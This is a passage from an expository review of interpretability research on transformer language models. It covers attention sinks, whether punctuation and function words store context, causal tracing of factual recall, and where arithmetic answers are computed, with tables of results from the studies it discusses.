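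When Sun and colleagues left early positions out of the training loss, the sink rate fell to 13% with only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, and to 1.2% when the range began at 2,048. These results are harder to explain if sinks mainly protect long texts from over-mixing, because models that only had to predict tokens late in a long text should then have needed sinks most. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help with predictions that depend on nearby tokens. Sinks may still reduce mixing in the models that have them, but preventing over-mixing seems unlikely to be the main reason they form.

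### Can the first position carry information about the text?

A BOS token normally can't take in information from the rest of the prompt, because it attends only to itself. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let BOS attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model was reading it. They kept the causal mask for every other position. The models, some of which also process images, needed no retraining.

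The researchers tested whether BOS had gained information about the prompt by trying to match its vector to the correct input out of 500. They succeeded in up to 68% of cases with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Qwen3-VL averaged 78.6% on four image benchmarks, up from 77.3% with the same prompt and the normal mask. Llama-3.1-8B's average on four text benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 60.9%, although it did better on one of them when simply asked for the answer. The researchers used a tenth of the data to choose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, so using the same layer throughout might help less.

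The change also weakened the sink. The share of attention that BOS received fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 2 points in Llama, which gained more in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the new information in BOS from the benefit of attending more to the rest of the prompt. They show that the first position can carry a summary if it is allowed to gather one, but its normal function as a sink can't depend on carrying one.

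### Which other tokens can take over?

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tested whether a sink would form at a special token placed away from the start of a text. The researchers replaced one token with the "end of sequence" token, which marks where a document finishes. In models without gates, this token became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests. When the text had no such token, the sink formed at the first position.

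A full stop can also substitute for the first token. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, whatever comes before them. They therefore take in little information from other tokens, much like the first token.

Models that process both text and images can have sinks at image tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that removing one of these sinks from models with full attention returned its share of attention to the text sink. The models' answers stayed nearly the same, so the image sink was largely replaceable.

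Vision transformers divide an image into patches and usually have no causal mask, so no patch has the special status that a causal mask gives the first token. As Rola (2026) recounts in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, Darcet and colleagues found that these models often use a few patches to store global information, and that those patches have unusually large vectors. They added register tokens, learned vectors that correspond to no part of the image, to take over this role. Unlike a BOS token under a causal mask, a register can gather information from the whole input, so it can do more than absorb spare attention.

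Rola examined how much single tokens matter to mixing in three sizes of DINOv2, an image model from Meta with four registers and a class token, which summarises the image. The measure compares where different tokens direct their attention:

$$\kappa(A)=\frac12\max_{i,j}\sum_k|A_{ik}-A_{jk}|,\qquad \Delta_i=\kappa(A)-\kappa_{-i}(A)$$

Row $i$ of the matrix $A$ lists the attention weights that token $i$ gives to every token, averaged over heads and images. The coefficient $\kappa$ is the difference between the two most dissimilar rows, and $\kappa_{-i}$ is the same quantity when we ignore pairs that include token $i$. Suppose two patches have the rows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and a register has the row (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Then $\kappa$ is 0.6, and it falls to 0.1 if we ignore the register but stays at 0.6 if we ignore either patch. Only the register therefore has a positive score,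 which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

A register or the class token had the highest score in 6 of 12 layers in the small model, 7 of 12 in the medium one and 13 of 24 in the large one. In those layers, the highest score reached 0.16 and usually belonged to the same register. In the remaining layers, the highest score belonged to a patch and was typically about 0.001, so no single token affected the measure much.

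Rola's analysis is weaker evidence of a special role than an ablation would be, because it leaves the model's computation unchanged and doesn't measure any effect on the output. A high score means that a token's own attention is unusual, whereas a sink receives a lot of attention from other tokens. A low score can also result from redundancy, since two equally unusual registers could each score close to zero. Averaging over images probably favours registers, because a patch's attention changes with what the image shows there. Still, the results suggest that the registers aren't interchangeable, even though they all start as extra tokens with no content of their own.

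## Do punctuation and other minor tokens store the context?

Full stops, commas, articles and the fixed words of a prompt template have little meaning, but several research teams think that language models use these positions to collect information from the preceding text. The vectors there contain a surprising amount of information about that text. It is less clear that models rely on it, and the results differ between models.

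### Why a full stop could hold a sentence

Under the causal mask, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "The spy helped the poet.", the vector at "spy" can contain nothing about the poet. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, expected the full stop to represent the whole sentence because it is the first position where the whole sentence is available. The token "poet" can attend to all the same words, but nothing yet shows that the sentence is over. Later tokens could then attend to the full stop instead of to every word in the sentence. A full stop also means little by itself, so its vector presumably has more room for information from other tokens.

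Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, extend the idea to all very common tokens. They counted tokens in a large training corpus and labeled the 122 most frequent, which together made up 40% of the text, "function tokens". These are mostly punctuation, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. They call all other tokens content tokens. According to their function token hypothesis, function tokens activate whichever features of the context best predict what comes next.

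They attribute this to training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and grouped its predictions by whether the current and next tokens were function or content tokens. The loss was 4.27 when a content token followed a function token, 3.08 when it followed another content token, and below 1.9 when the next token was a function token. After "the", almost any noun is grammatical, so the model needs the wider context to choose one. Training therefore puts strong pressure on the model to include that context in the vectors at function tokens.

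This argument explains why a model would gather context at "the" to predict the next word. It doesn't show that the position works as a store, because a store is useful only if later positions read from it.

### How much text can researchers recover from one token?

McCoy and colleagues tested seven models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27b. At five depths in each model, they took the vector at the final full stop and trained a separate six-layer transformer to write out the preceding text from that vector alone. Some sentences had the form "The spy helped the poet", with nouns drawn from 80 occupations and verbs from a list of 16, giving about 100,000 combinations. The separate transformer reconstructed these perfectly at every depth. It usually got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly right, and more than half of the sentences with more complicated grammar.

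The vectors seem to store a sentence's words and their order more than a summary of it. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors with artificial approximations, the ones that worked best for complicated sentences recorded each word's distance from the start and end of the sentence. Approximations based on each word's grammatical role did substantially worse.

The scores were perfect even at the first layer, where the full stop has had only one round of attention. An average of a few words' value vectors can retain traces of each word, and a strong enough decoder can pick out those traces whether or not the model uses them. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't show that the language models use the information, because the newly trained transformer did the reading. In a later experiment they examined a model's own answers, but they replaced the vectors at all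 the input tokens, so the results aren't specific to full stops.

Comparing different kinds of token is more informative. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, combined a token's vectors from all layers into a single vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the original model to regenerate the text before that token. The score for token $i$ is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

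where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the vector makes the earlier text easy to reconstruct. On pieces of Wikipedia articles, articles and other determiners had the lowest scores along with punctuation, and nouns had some of the highest. The pattern held across the OPT, Phi and Llama families. One might have expected the opposite, since a noun such as "Tokyo" at least hints at the topic and "the" doesn't. The result fits the idea that tokens with little meaning have more room for context.

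This result still shows what a decoder can extract, which may differ from what the model uses. In the number-base experiment described earlier, a simple formula could recover a quotient from a position's vector almost perfectly, but the model didn't use the quotient. Here the decoder was an entire language model with its own training, so it could probably find information that the original model's attention heads never read.

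Zhang and colleagues studied features instead of whole texts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a vector down into a sum of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They ran about 5 million tokens of text through Gemma2-9B and recorded which tokens activated each feature at least once. In a middle layer, the full stop alone activated 51% of the features, and the ten most common tokens together activated 76%.

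Frequency could account for much of this. The 15 most common tokens make up about 23% of ordinary text, so each would appear roughly 75,000 times in a sample of that size. A noun that appears 50 times has 1,500 times fewer chances to activate a feature. But frequency doesn't explain why the full stop's coverage rose from 23% in an early layer to 51% in the middle one, since the same full stops were present in both. The rise may reflect context arriving from other positions, but each layer had its own autoencoder, and these may differ in how many features they activate per token.

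Zhang and colleagues also changed the model's output by activating features at a line break. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B normally answered "Japan" when asked where Mount Fuji is. Activating a "Speak Chinese" feature at the final line break of the prompt made it give the same answer in Chinese, and activating a "Russia" feature made it answer "Russia". But in Gemma's chat format, that line break is the last position before the answer, so the same edit would presumably work with any token in that place.

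### What happens when the tokens are deleted?

If minor tokens store context that a model needs, deleting them should lower its performance. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU and BABILong-4k, a test that hides a few simple facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated prose. They also asked GPT-4o to delete only the stop words (common words such as "and" and "in") and punctuation marks that could be removed without changing the meaning. These are the average scores over the four models.

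| Text removed from the prompt | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3% | 38.7% |
| Articles | 39.3% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 39.2% | 34.8% |
| Stop words | 35.1% | 32.9% |
| Stop words and punctuation | 34.1% | 31.6% |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe | 38.0% | 34.2% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often keep important contextual signals in these tokens. But the largest losses came from removing stop words, which contribute to meaning. Without "from" and "to", the sentence "Mary went from the kitchen to the garden" no longer shows where Mary is. Removing only punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU and four on BABILong, where it also removes the boundaries between the relevant facts and the surrounding prose.

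Deletion also produces text that is rare in training data. A model might do worse on "capital France is Paris" simply because people rarely write that way. Deletion shifts the positions of later tokens too, but this is probably a smaller problem, because closing a gap hardly affected the models in the experiment with outdated records.

The GPT-4o condition was meant to control for changes in meaning, and scores still fell. However, the BABILong results fit poorly with the idea that minor tokens store context. Mistral-7B scored 31.2% after GPT-4o's supposedly safe deletions and 31.4% after the removal of all stop words and punctuation. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 30.8% and 32.2%, respectively. If scores fell because the models lost places to store context, GPT-4o's deletions should have done less harm, because they left more of those places intact. GPT-4o may have damaged the long texts in some other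 way while editing them.

### Keeping only the punctuation

Overwriting vectors inside the model avoids changing the text. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did this in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, using GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek code model and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They trained all three to answer short logic puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", with true, false or unknown. Accuracy after training was 93–96%.

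The researchers tested whether punctuation was necessary by setting the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero at the output of one layer. They tested whether it was sufficient by keeping those vectors and setting all the others to zero. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in layers 7 to 11, the last five of its twelve layers. In DeepSeek, it was sufficient in the first and last layers and necessary only in the first. In Gemma, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but no layer showed it to be both necessary and sufficient.

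The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for storage when we consider the two punctuation marks separately. In layers 7 to 11, the question mark was sufficient by itself. But it comes at or near the last position, where a late-layer vector can look sufficient whatever the token is, so this part of the result probably has little to do with punctuation.

The full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, which fits the idea that they hold the facts while the model is still processing them. At layer 4, keeping only the question mark gave high accuracy, so its vector must already have contained enough information to answer. Yet zeroing only the full stops there gave low accuracy, even though the question mark and every other word were left intact. If the model no longer needed the information at the full stops, losing it can't explain the low accuracy.

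Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. To check, they kept the question mark, zeroed the full stops, and kept one in fifteen, one in five, half or four in five of the remaining tokens. Accuracy fell as they kept more, even though the model then had more of its normal information. This suggests that the zeros disrupted how later layers divide their attention, a danger of zero ablation that Li and Janson described. The full stops may therefore be "necessary" in this experiment without storing anything the model needed.

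Keeping only the full stops at layer 7 gave high accuracy, which is also odd. The facts and rules come before the question, so the causal mask prevents the full stops that end them from containing anything about it, and a model left with only those vectors should have no information about what was asked. Perhaps some prompts had a full stop after the question, or the facts alone made the answer fairly predictable.

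A third experiment provides the best evidence in the study because it copied vectors between prompts. The researchers replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one at the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. When they made the swap at layer 4, DeepSeek answered as if it had read the new sentence about 60% of the time, compared with about 20% at most other layers. In GPT-2 the effect also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the vectors at the sentence's words instead lost much of its effect at around the same depth, as one would expect if their content had moved to the full stop by then. Swapping the full stop had little effect in Gemma at any layer.

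### Template words in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt gives a model some solved examples before the question, usually in a fixed format such as "Article: ... Answer: ...". Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, used prompts with four examples to study which parts of the examples matter. They divided the tokens into the template, stop words (here mainly punctuation and conjunctions) and content words. After the model had processed the whole prompt normally, they masked attention to limit which parts of the examples the question could attend to, but always left the instructions and the examples' answers visible.

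The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks for three models of that period.

| Parts of the examples visible to the question | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples at all | 36.0% | 59.5% | 54.6% |
| Content words | 37.9% | 49.5% | 47.9% |
| Stop words | 59.4% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| Template | 67.3% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Content and stop words | 37.9% | 57.4% | 48.9% |
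| Template and stop words | 66.9% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| Everything | 70.7% | 80.2% | 81.6% |

The models did almost as well with the content words hidden as with everything visible, even though content words far outnumber the rest. Hiding the template lowered their performance by 23 to 33 percentage points.

Some of that loss has little to do with stored context. On AG News, a four-category article classification task, Llama 2 7B scored 49.0% when it could attend only to stop words and 0.9% when it could also attend to content words. Random guessing would give 25%, so a model that scores 0.9% is probably failing to name any category. The template tokens appear to signal that a label comes next, and without them the content words may lead the model to continue in some other way. When Bai and colleagues deleted the template, accuracy fell to 0% on every task, and restoring just the last word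 of the prompt brought it back.

A second comparison tests storage more directly. Masking the content words preserves any information from them that is already stored at other positions, while deleting the words removes that information too. Llama 33B averaged 80.1% with the content words masked and 70.4% with them deleted, and Llama 7B averaged 72.8% and 54.9%. In two other models, the gap was 5.5 and 12.8 points. The content words therefore helped even when the question could not attend to them, so some of their information must have passed through other positions.

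This is evidence that models gather information at intermediate positions and use it, though it doesn't show which positions. The examples' answers were visible in both conditions and also come after the content, so they could have carried some of that information. Deletion also makes the examples look strange, which could account for some of the gap.

### Do function words relay information?

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested a version of the hypothesis in which function tokens form a chain of relays, where each would preserve the context over a short distance until the next takes over. If so, removing the function tokens between a word and its context should do more harm than removing other tokens, and the difference should grow with the distance between the two.

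The experiment measured the probability that a model gave to a content word in a Wikipedia text. It then replaced every article, every preposition or every punctuation mark in a window before the word with a line break, and measured how the probability changed. Windows ranged from 5 to 105 tokens. Removing almost anything from a text makes the next word harder to predict, so a control replaced the same number of randomly chosen content words. The table shows the number of window sizes at which replacing function tokens lowered the probability more than the control did.

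| Tokens replaced | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 7 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Prepositions | 7 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| Punctuation | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Only prepositions in OPT fit the prediction. With a window of 5 tokens, replacing them lowered the target's probability by 0.064, compared with 0.126 for the control. With a window of 50, replacing them lowered it by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for the control. The 16 results are not independent because the windows are nested, and repeated runs sometimes gave estimates that differed by a factor of two. Prepositions also show who did what to whom, so replacing them may have lowered the probability by removing that information rather than any stored context.

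Replacing punctuation almost never did more damage than the control in any of the three models. This is evidence against punctuation having a special storage role in ordinary text, but the choice of replacement weakens it. The line break is itself one of the most common function tokens, ranking fourth in Zhang and colleagues' list, so replacing a comma with a line break may swap one possible store for another. Dangal and Shakya accept that a rare token would have been a cleaner substitute.

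They also inserted commas between neighbouring content words to roughly mark clause boundaries. In GPT-2, with the target 80 tokens away, this lowered the target's probability by 0.007, while inserting the same number of random words lowered it by 0.029. They interpret this as a benefit of function tokens. However, the random words were inserted at random places, where they would often break up a phrase, so the comparison may mostly show that a stray comma is less disruptive than a stray word.

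The last test of the relay idea added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every function token, which raised average attention to these tokens by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT, they improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. They also got worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but that result comes from only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, not through how much attention they receive. The experiment supports the claim about attention better than the claim about vectors, since it never changed the vectors directly. But the lack of improvement is also compatible with full stops storing context, because a model that already gets enough information from a full stop would not benefit from attending to it more. The rise in attention was also modest, considering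 that adding 2 to a score multiplies the position's weight by about 7.4 before normalisation, and the researchers confirmed the rise only for tokens five places back.

### Does the role belong to the token, the place or the model?

Bai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a template's words from the effect of their position. They replaced "Article" and "Answer" with strings of random letters but kept the colons and line breaks. If the role depended on the words, the examples should have stopped helping. In Llama 33B, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% when every example used the same strings and to 64.2% when each used different ones, still well above the 54.6% it scored with no examples. Llama 7B's accuracy fell much further, from 74.8% to 15.5% and 11.6% respectively. For the larger model, much of the template words' usefulness seems to come from their place in a repeated structure,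 although the colons and line breaks may also have contributed.

Full stops are good candidates for storing context partly because they come at the end of a sentence, but this reason doesn't apply to the full stop in "Dr. Babbage". Articles and prepositions don't mark the end of a unit in the same way, so their low reconstruction scores need another explanation, perhaps that they have little meaning of their own or that the next word is hard to predict.

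The strongest objection to a general rule about token types is that results differ between models. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with shorter context windows compress more, and so depend more on punctuation. They call this speculative, and the windows they list don't match the results very well. GPT-2 has the shortest window, at about 1,000 tokens, but DeepSeek showed a larger effect than Gemma even though its window is 16,000 tokens and Gemma's is 8,000. They also retrained all of GPT-2's weights on the puzzles, but made only small additions to the other two models. Dangal and Shakya point instead to position encoding, because OPT has learned position vectors and LLaMA uses rotary encoding. But GPT-2 also has learned position vectors, and its prepositions showed no such effect. The two researchers suggest this is because GPT-2 has fewer layers, which a comparison of three models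 can't establish.

The two studies found opposite results for punctuation in GPT-2 small. After training on puzzles made of short, separate facts, the model depended heavily on full stops in the early layers. Without that training, replacing punctuation in Wikipedia text did no more harm than replacing content words. The studies used different tests, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn to store context in full stops when a task rewards it, and that this isn't a fixed property of the token or the architecture.

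The most plausible reading is that context routinely collects at many positions, and that particular models learn to read it from those that reliably mark the end of a unit. The swap between "Dave is nice" and "Ben is purple" could test this further. If the role depends on where a token falls, swapping the vector at the last word of a sentence might work nearly as well as swapping the one at the full stop, and swapping the one at the full stop after "Dr" should have very little effect.

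## Where in a prompt is the answer put together?

Everything an answer depends on must reach the last position through attention. Researchers have traced when this happens and what earlier positions contribute, mostly using short factual statements and simple sums. For facts, part of the computation happens at the last token of the subject's name, while for sums nearly all of it can happen at the last position.

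### Tracing a fact back to a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find the vectors that carry a fact through a model. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and ran each prompt three times. In the first run, they saved all the internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which usually damaged the prediction. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the saved vector at one position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer $o$ that it brings back:

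$$\text{IE}_{i,\ell} = P_{\text{noise}}\big(o \mid h_i^{(\ell)} \text{ restored}\big) - P_{\text{noise}}(o)$$

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a vector helped most at the last position in the last layers, as it does in any task, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. GPT-2 splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so in this example that token is "le", which has no meaning on its own.

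Meng and colleagues then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last token of the subject's name, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last position of the prompt. They proposed that the feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject once its whole name is available, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

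### How the last position gets the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied the second half of this process with attention masking. The researchers used about 1,200 facts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they stopped the last position from attending either to the subject or to the other words, over a few layers at a time. Blocking the other words, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, but only in later layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation before it receives information about the subject. The order was the same when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

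Meanwhile, the vector at the last token of the name accumulates facts about the subject. Geva and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary entries that scored highest for this vector at each layer. By the upper layers, nearly half of them also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the early feed-forward updates at this position cut the share of such words by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

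For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, the right answer was the top-scoring vocabulary entry in what attention added to the last position in at least one layer. In these cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 entries, in the vector at the subject. The share of prompts fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the other words. Attention was therefore selecting one of the many facts at the subject, using the relation already present at the last position. In this sense the answer is put together between the two positions, since neither has it in usable form beforehand.

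### What causal tracing locates

Meng and colleagues also used causal tracing to choose which layer's weights to edit to change a model's answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J knew in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

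Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which vectors carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows which weights can override it. Even for a single fact, tracing results may vary with the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. They tried only a few examples, so their results don't establish how common this variation is.

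The component responsible also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing in 17 models. At the last token of the name, the early feed-forward layers had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, as expected, but the early attention layers had the largest effects in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) had already found a strong early attention effect at this position in GPT-J, and suggested that it comes from recognising a name made of several tokens.

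These objections concern layers and components, and they do little to undermine the special role of the last subject token. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal this role, and note that edits work better on average at that token than at other positions.

### Can a model do sums at the last position alone?

A sum has no subject whose properties the model can look up, so less of the computation might happen at the earlier positions. Mamidanna and colleagues tested how little information a model needs to pass between positions to answer a sum without writing out intermediate steps. They restricted Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, in three stages.

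In layers 0 to 14, context-aware mean ablation removed any information a position had gathered about the other numbers but kept information about the form of the prompt, so no position could start combining the numbers before layer 15. In layers 15 and 16, the last position could attend to all the others, while each of the others could attend only to itself and BOS. From layer 17 onwards, the last position was also limited to itself and BOS, so the rest of the sum had to be computed there from information already gathered.

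The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also gets right. They developed the restrictions for A + B + C in Llama-3-8B, then applied the same ones to other sums and to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, full model's accuracy | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, full model's accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
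| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The restricted models did almost as well as the full ones on most of the three-number sums. The exception was A − B + C in Llama-3-8B, which even the full model usually got wrong. The restriction hurt multiplication most. It also hurt simple addition more than the longer sums, but this partly depended on the wording. Faithfulness in Llama-3-8B rose from 85.4% to 100% when the prompt read "The sum of A and B is".

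A restricted model could succeed by a method that the full model never uses. To check, Mamidanna and colleagues stopped the last position in the full Llama-3-8B from attending to anything but itself and BOS, in one layer at a time. Accuracy dropped by a large amount on every task when they did this in layer 15, and it dropped on all but two tasks when they did it in layer 16. On A + B + C, the full model kept 98.8% of its accuracy with only five of the 64 attention heads in these two layers, and the same five were the most important in the restricted model. Three of the five attended mainly to the first, second and third number respectively. This is good evidence that the restricted model works in much the same way as the full one.

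The method failed almost completely on sums that needed more interpretation. Given "John has A cookies. Jane has B cookies. Together they have", the full Llama-3-8B was right 99.8% of the time, but faithfulness was 0.5%. On a short Python program that stored two numbers as variables and printed their sum, faithfulness was 0.1%. Mamidanna and colleagues think these prompts require additional components for understanding language or code. The model may first copy each number to another position, which the method's restrictions prevent. In the program, for example, "print(a + b)" comes after the values of a and b, so the model could plausibly copy those values to the tokens "a" and "b" there.

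Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, needed a longer transfer of seven or eight layers, and their faithfulness on two-number problems was still only 44–79%. All four models represent each number in these problems as a single token. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so they may have to combine information across more positions to represent an operand.

### One sum, position by position

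We can follow the prompt "42 + 20 + 15 = " through the restricted Llama-3-8B. The prompt has ten tokens, counting BOS and the spaces, and the last one is a space.

| Position | Layers 0–14 | Layers 15–16 | Layers 17–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: BOS | The same in every prompt | Stays visible to every position | Stays visible to every position |
| 1: "42" | Represents 42 as the first number of a sum | Passes 42 to position 9, mainly through a head in layer 16 | Has no further effect |
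| 4: "20" | Represents 20 as the second number, with nothing about 42 | Passes 20 to position 9, mainly through a head in layer 15 | Has no further effect |
| 7: "15" | Represents 15 as the third number, with nothing about 42 or 20 | Passes 15 to position 9, mainly through another head in layer 15 | Has no further effect |
| 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8: signs and spaces | Represent the form of the sum | Visible to position 9 | Have no further effect |
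| 9: final space | Represents a three-number sum that needs an answer | Collects the three numbers | Computes 77 |

The causal mask would allow position 4 to compute 42 + 20 and store 62 for later. In the restricted model, position 4 can't do this because its vector contains nothing about the 42, yet the answers are almost always right. Both additions must therefore happen at the final space, where the correct answer usually enters the top three candidates around layer 24.

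The two additions may still happen one after the other at the final space. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) looked for intermediate results in Llama-3.2-3B on problems with more than one operation. In 63.6% of 4,401 prompts, the intermediate result was the top-scoring token at some point between layers 16 and 27, and it always reached the top after a feed-forward update.

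The same paper found that removing attention from layer 0 made 95.7% of answers wrong. This is compatible with a 15-layer wait if early attention mainly establishes what kind of problem the prompt contains. Removing attention also deletes what it contributes in every prompt of the same form, whereas context-aware mean ablation preserves that contribution.

### Readable at a position but not used there

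Finding an intermediate result inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. A model can also use information before a simple method can read it. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) followed the last position of prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" through the 44 layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model. At each layer, they converted the vector at that position into its highest-scoring tokens. The plus sign became the top token at layer 37 in 97.6% of the prompts, but the operation was apparently affecting the calculation more than 20 layers earlier. When they replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the one from a matching subtraction prompt, the probability of the right sum fell by more than 30%.

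The opposite happened in the number-base experiment by Darade and Thorat, where the quotient $N/B^D$ was easy to read at the position of $D$ but the answer did not depend on it. The correct digit is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the formula divides 255 by 16 to get 15.94, drops the fraction, and takes the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 15. In the test prompts, the token for $D$ comes after $N$ and $B$, so the model could compute the quotient at that position and pass it on. A linear fit to the vector at that position explained 96% of the variation in the quotient, compared with 50% for a linear fit to the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$.

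The output positions finish reading from this position by the fourth layer, and masking other ranges of layers narrowed this down further. Masking layer 0 alone did not reduce accuracy. Masking layers 0 and 1 cut it from 99.83% to 73.08%, and also masking layer 2 cut it to 55.85%. Masking layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91.04%, but also masking layer 1 cut it to 35.06%. Layer 1 is thus the most important, and at that point the vector at $D$ has been through only one layer.

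The transplants of keys and values described earlier support the same conclusion. Copying them in layer 1 alone, from a prompt with a different $D$, switched the answer to the donor's in 67.63% of cases. Copying them in every layer did so in almost all cases. Donors with a different $N$ never changed the answer, although they should have if the output positions had been reading the quotient. For example, a donor with $N = 100$ instead of 255 has a quotient of 6.25, so a model that relied on the quotient at this position would switch its answer from 15 to 6.

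The quotient is readable at the position of $D$ even though that position doesn't pass it on. This is partly a by-product of how the network mixes its inputs, since some of the quotient was readable even before training. Darade and Thorat also point out that all positions share the same weights. A calculation that is useful at the output positions may therefore also run at the position of $D$ without affecting the answer. This is a general problem for claims about special positions, because decoding can find a complete intermediate result at a position that only supplies one digit.

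Their experiments cover the route from $D$ to the output. A wider search for sufficient routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions mostly separately, as the three numbers do in Llama-3-8B. How the output positions then combine them remains unknown.

### How early does the last position take over?

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) measured how much each position matters at each layer in *KVComm*, while looking for an efficient way for one model to pass information to another. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from three subject areas of MMLU. At a chosen layer, they set the vector at a single position to zero, or kept that vector and set all the others to zero. Importance varied between positions and layers, but the last position came to matter most in the later layers, in both models and all three subject areas.

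Some of this is inevitable, because in the top layer only the last position affects the next token. The result is useful because the last position takes over before the top layer, which fits the short transfer in the arithmetic experiments. Zeroing can exaggerate a position's importance, though. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the pattern may differ for other tasks.

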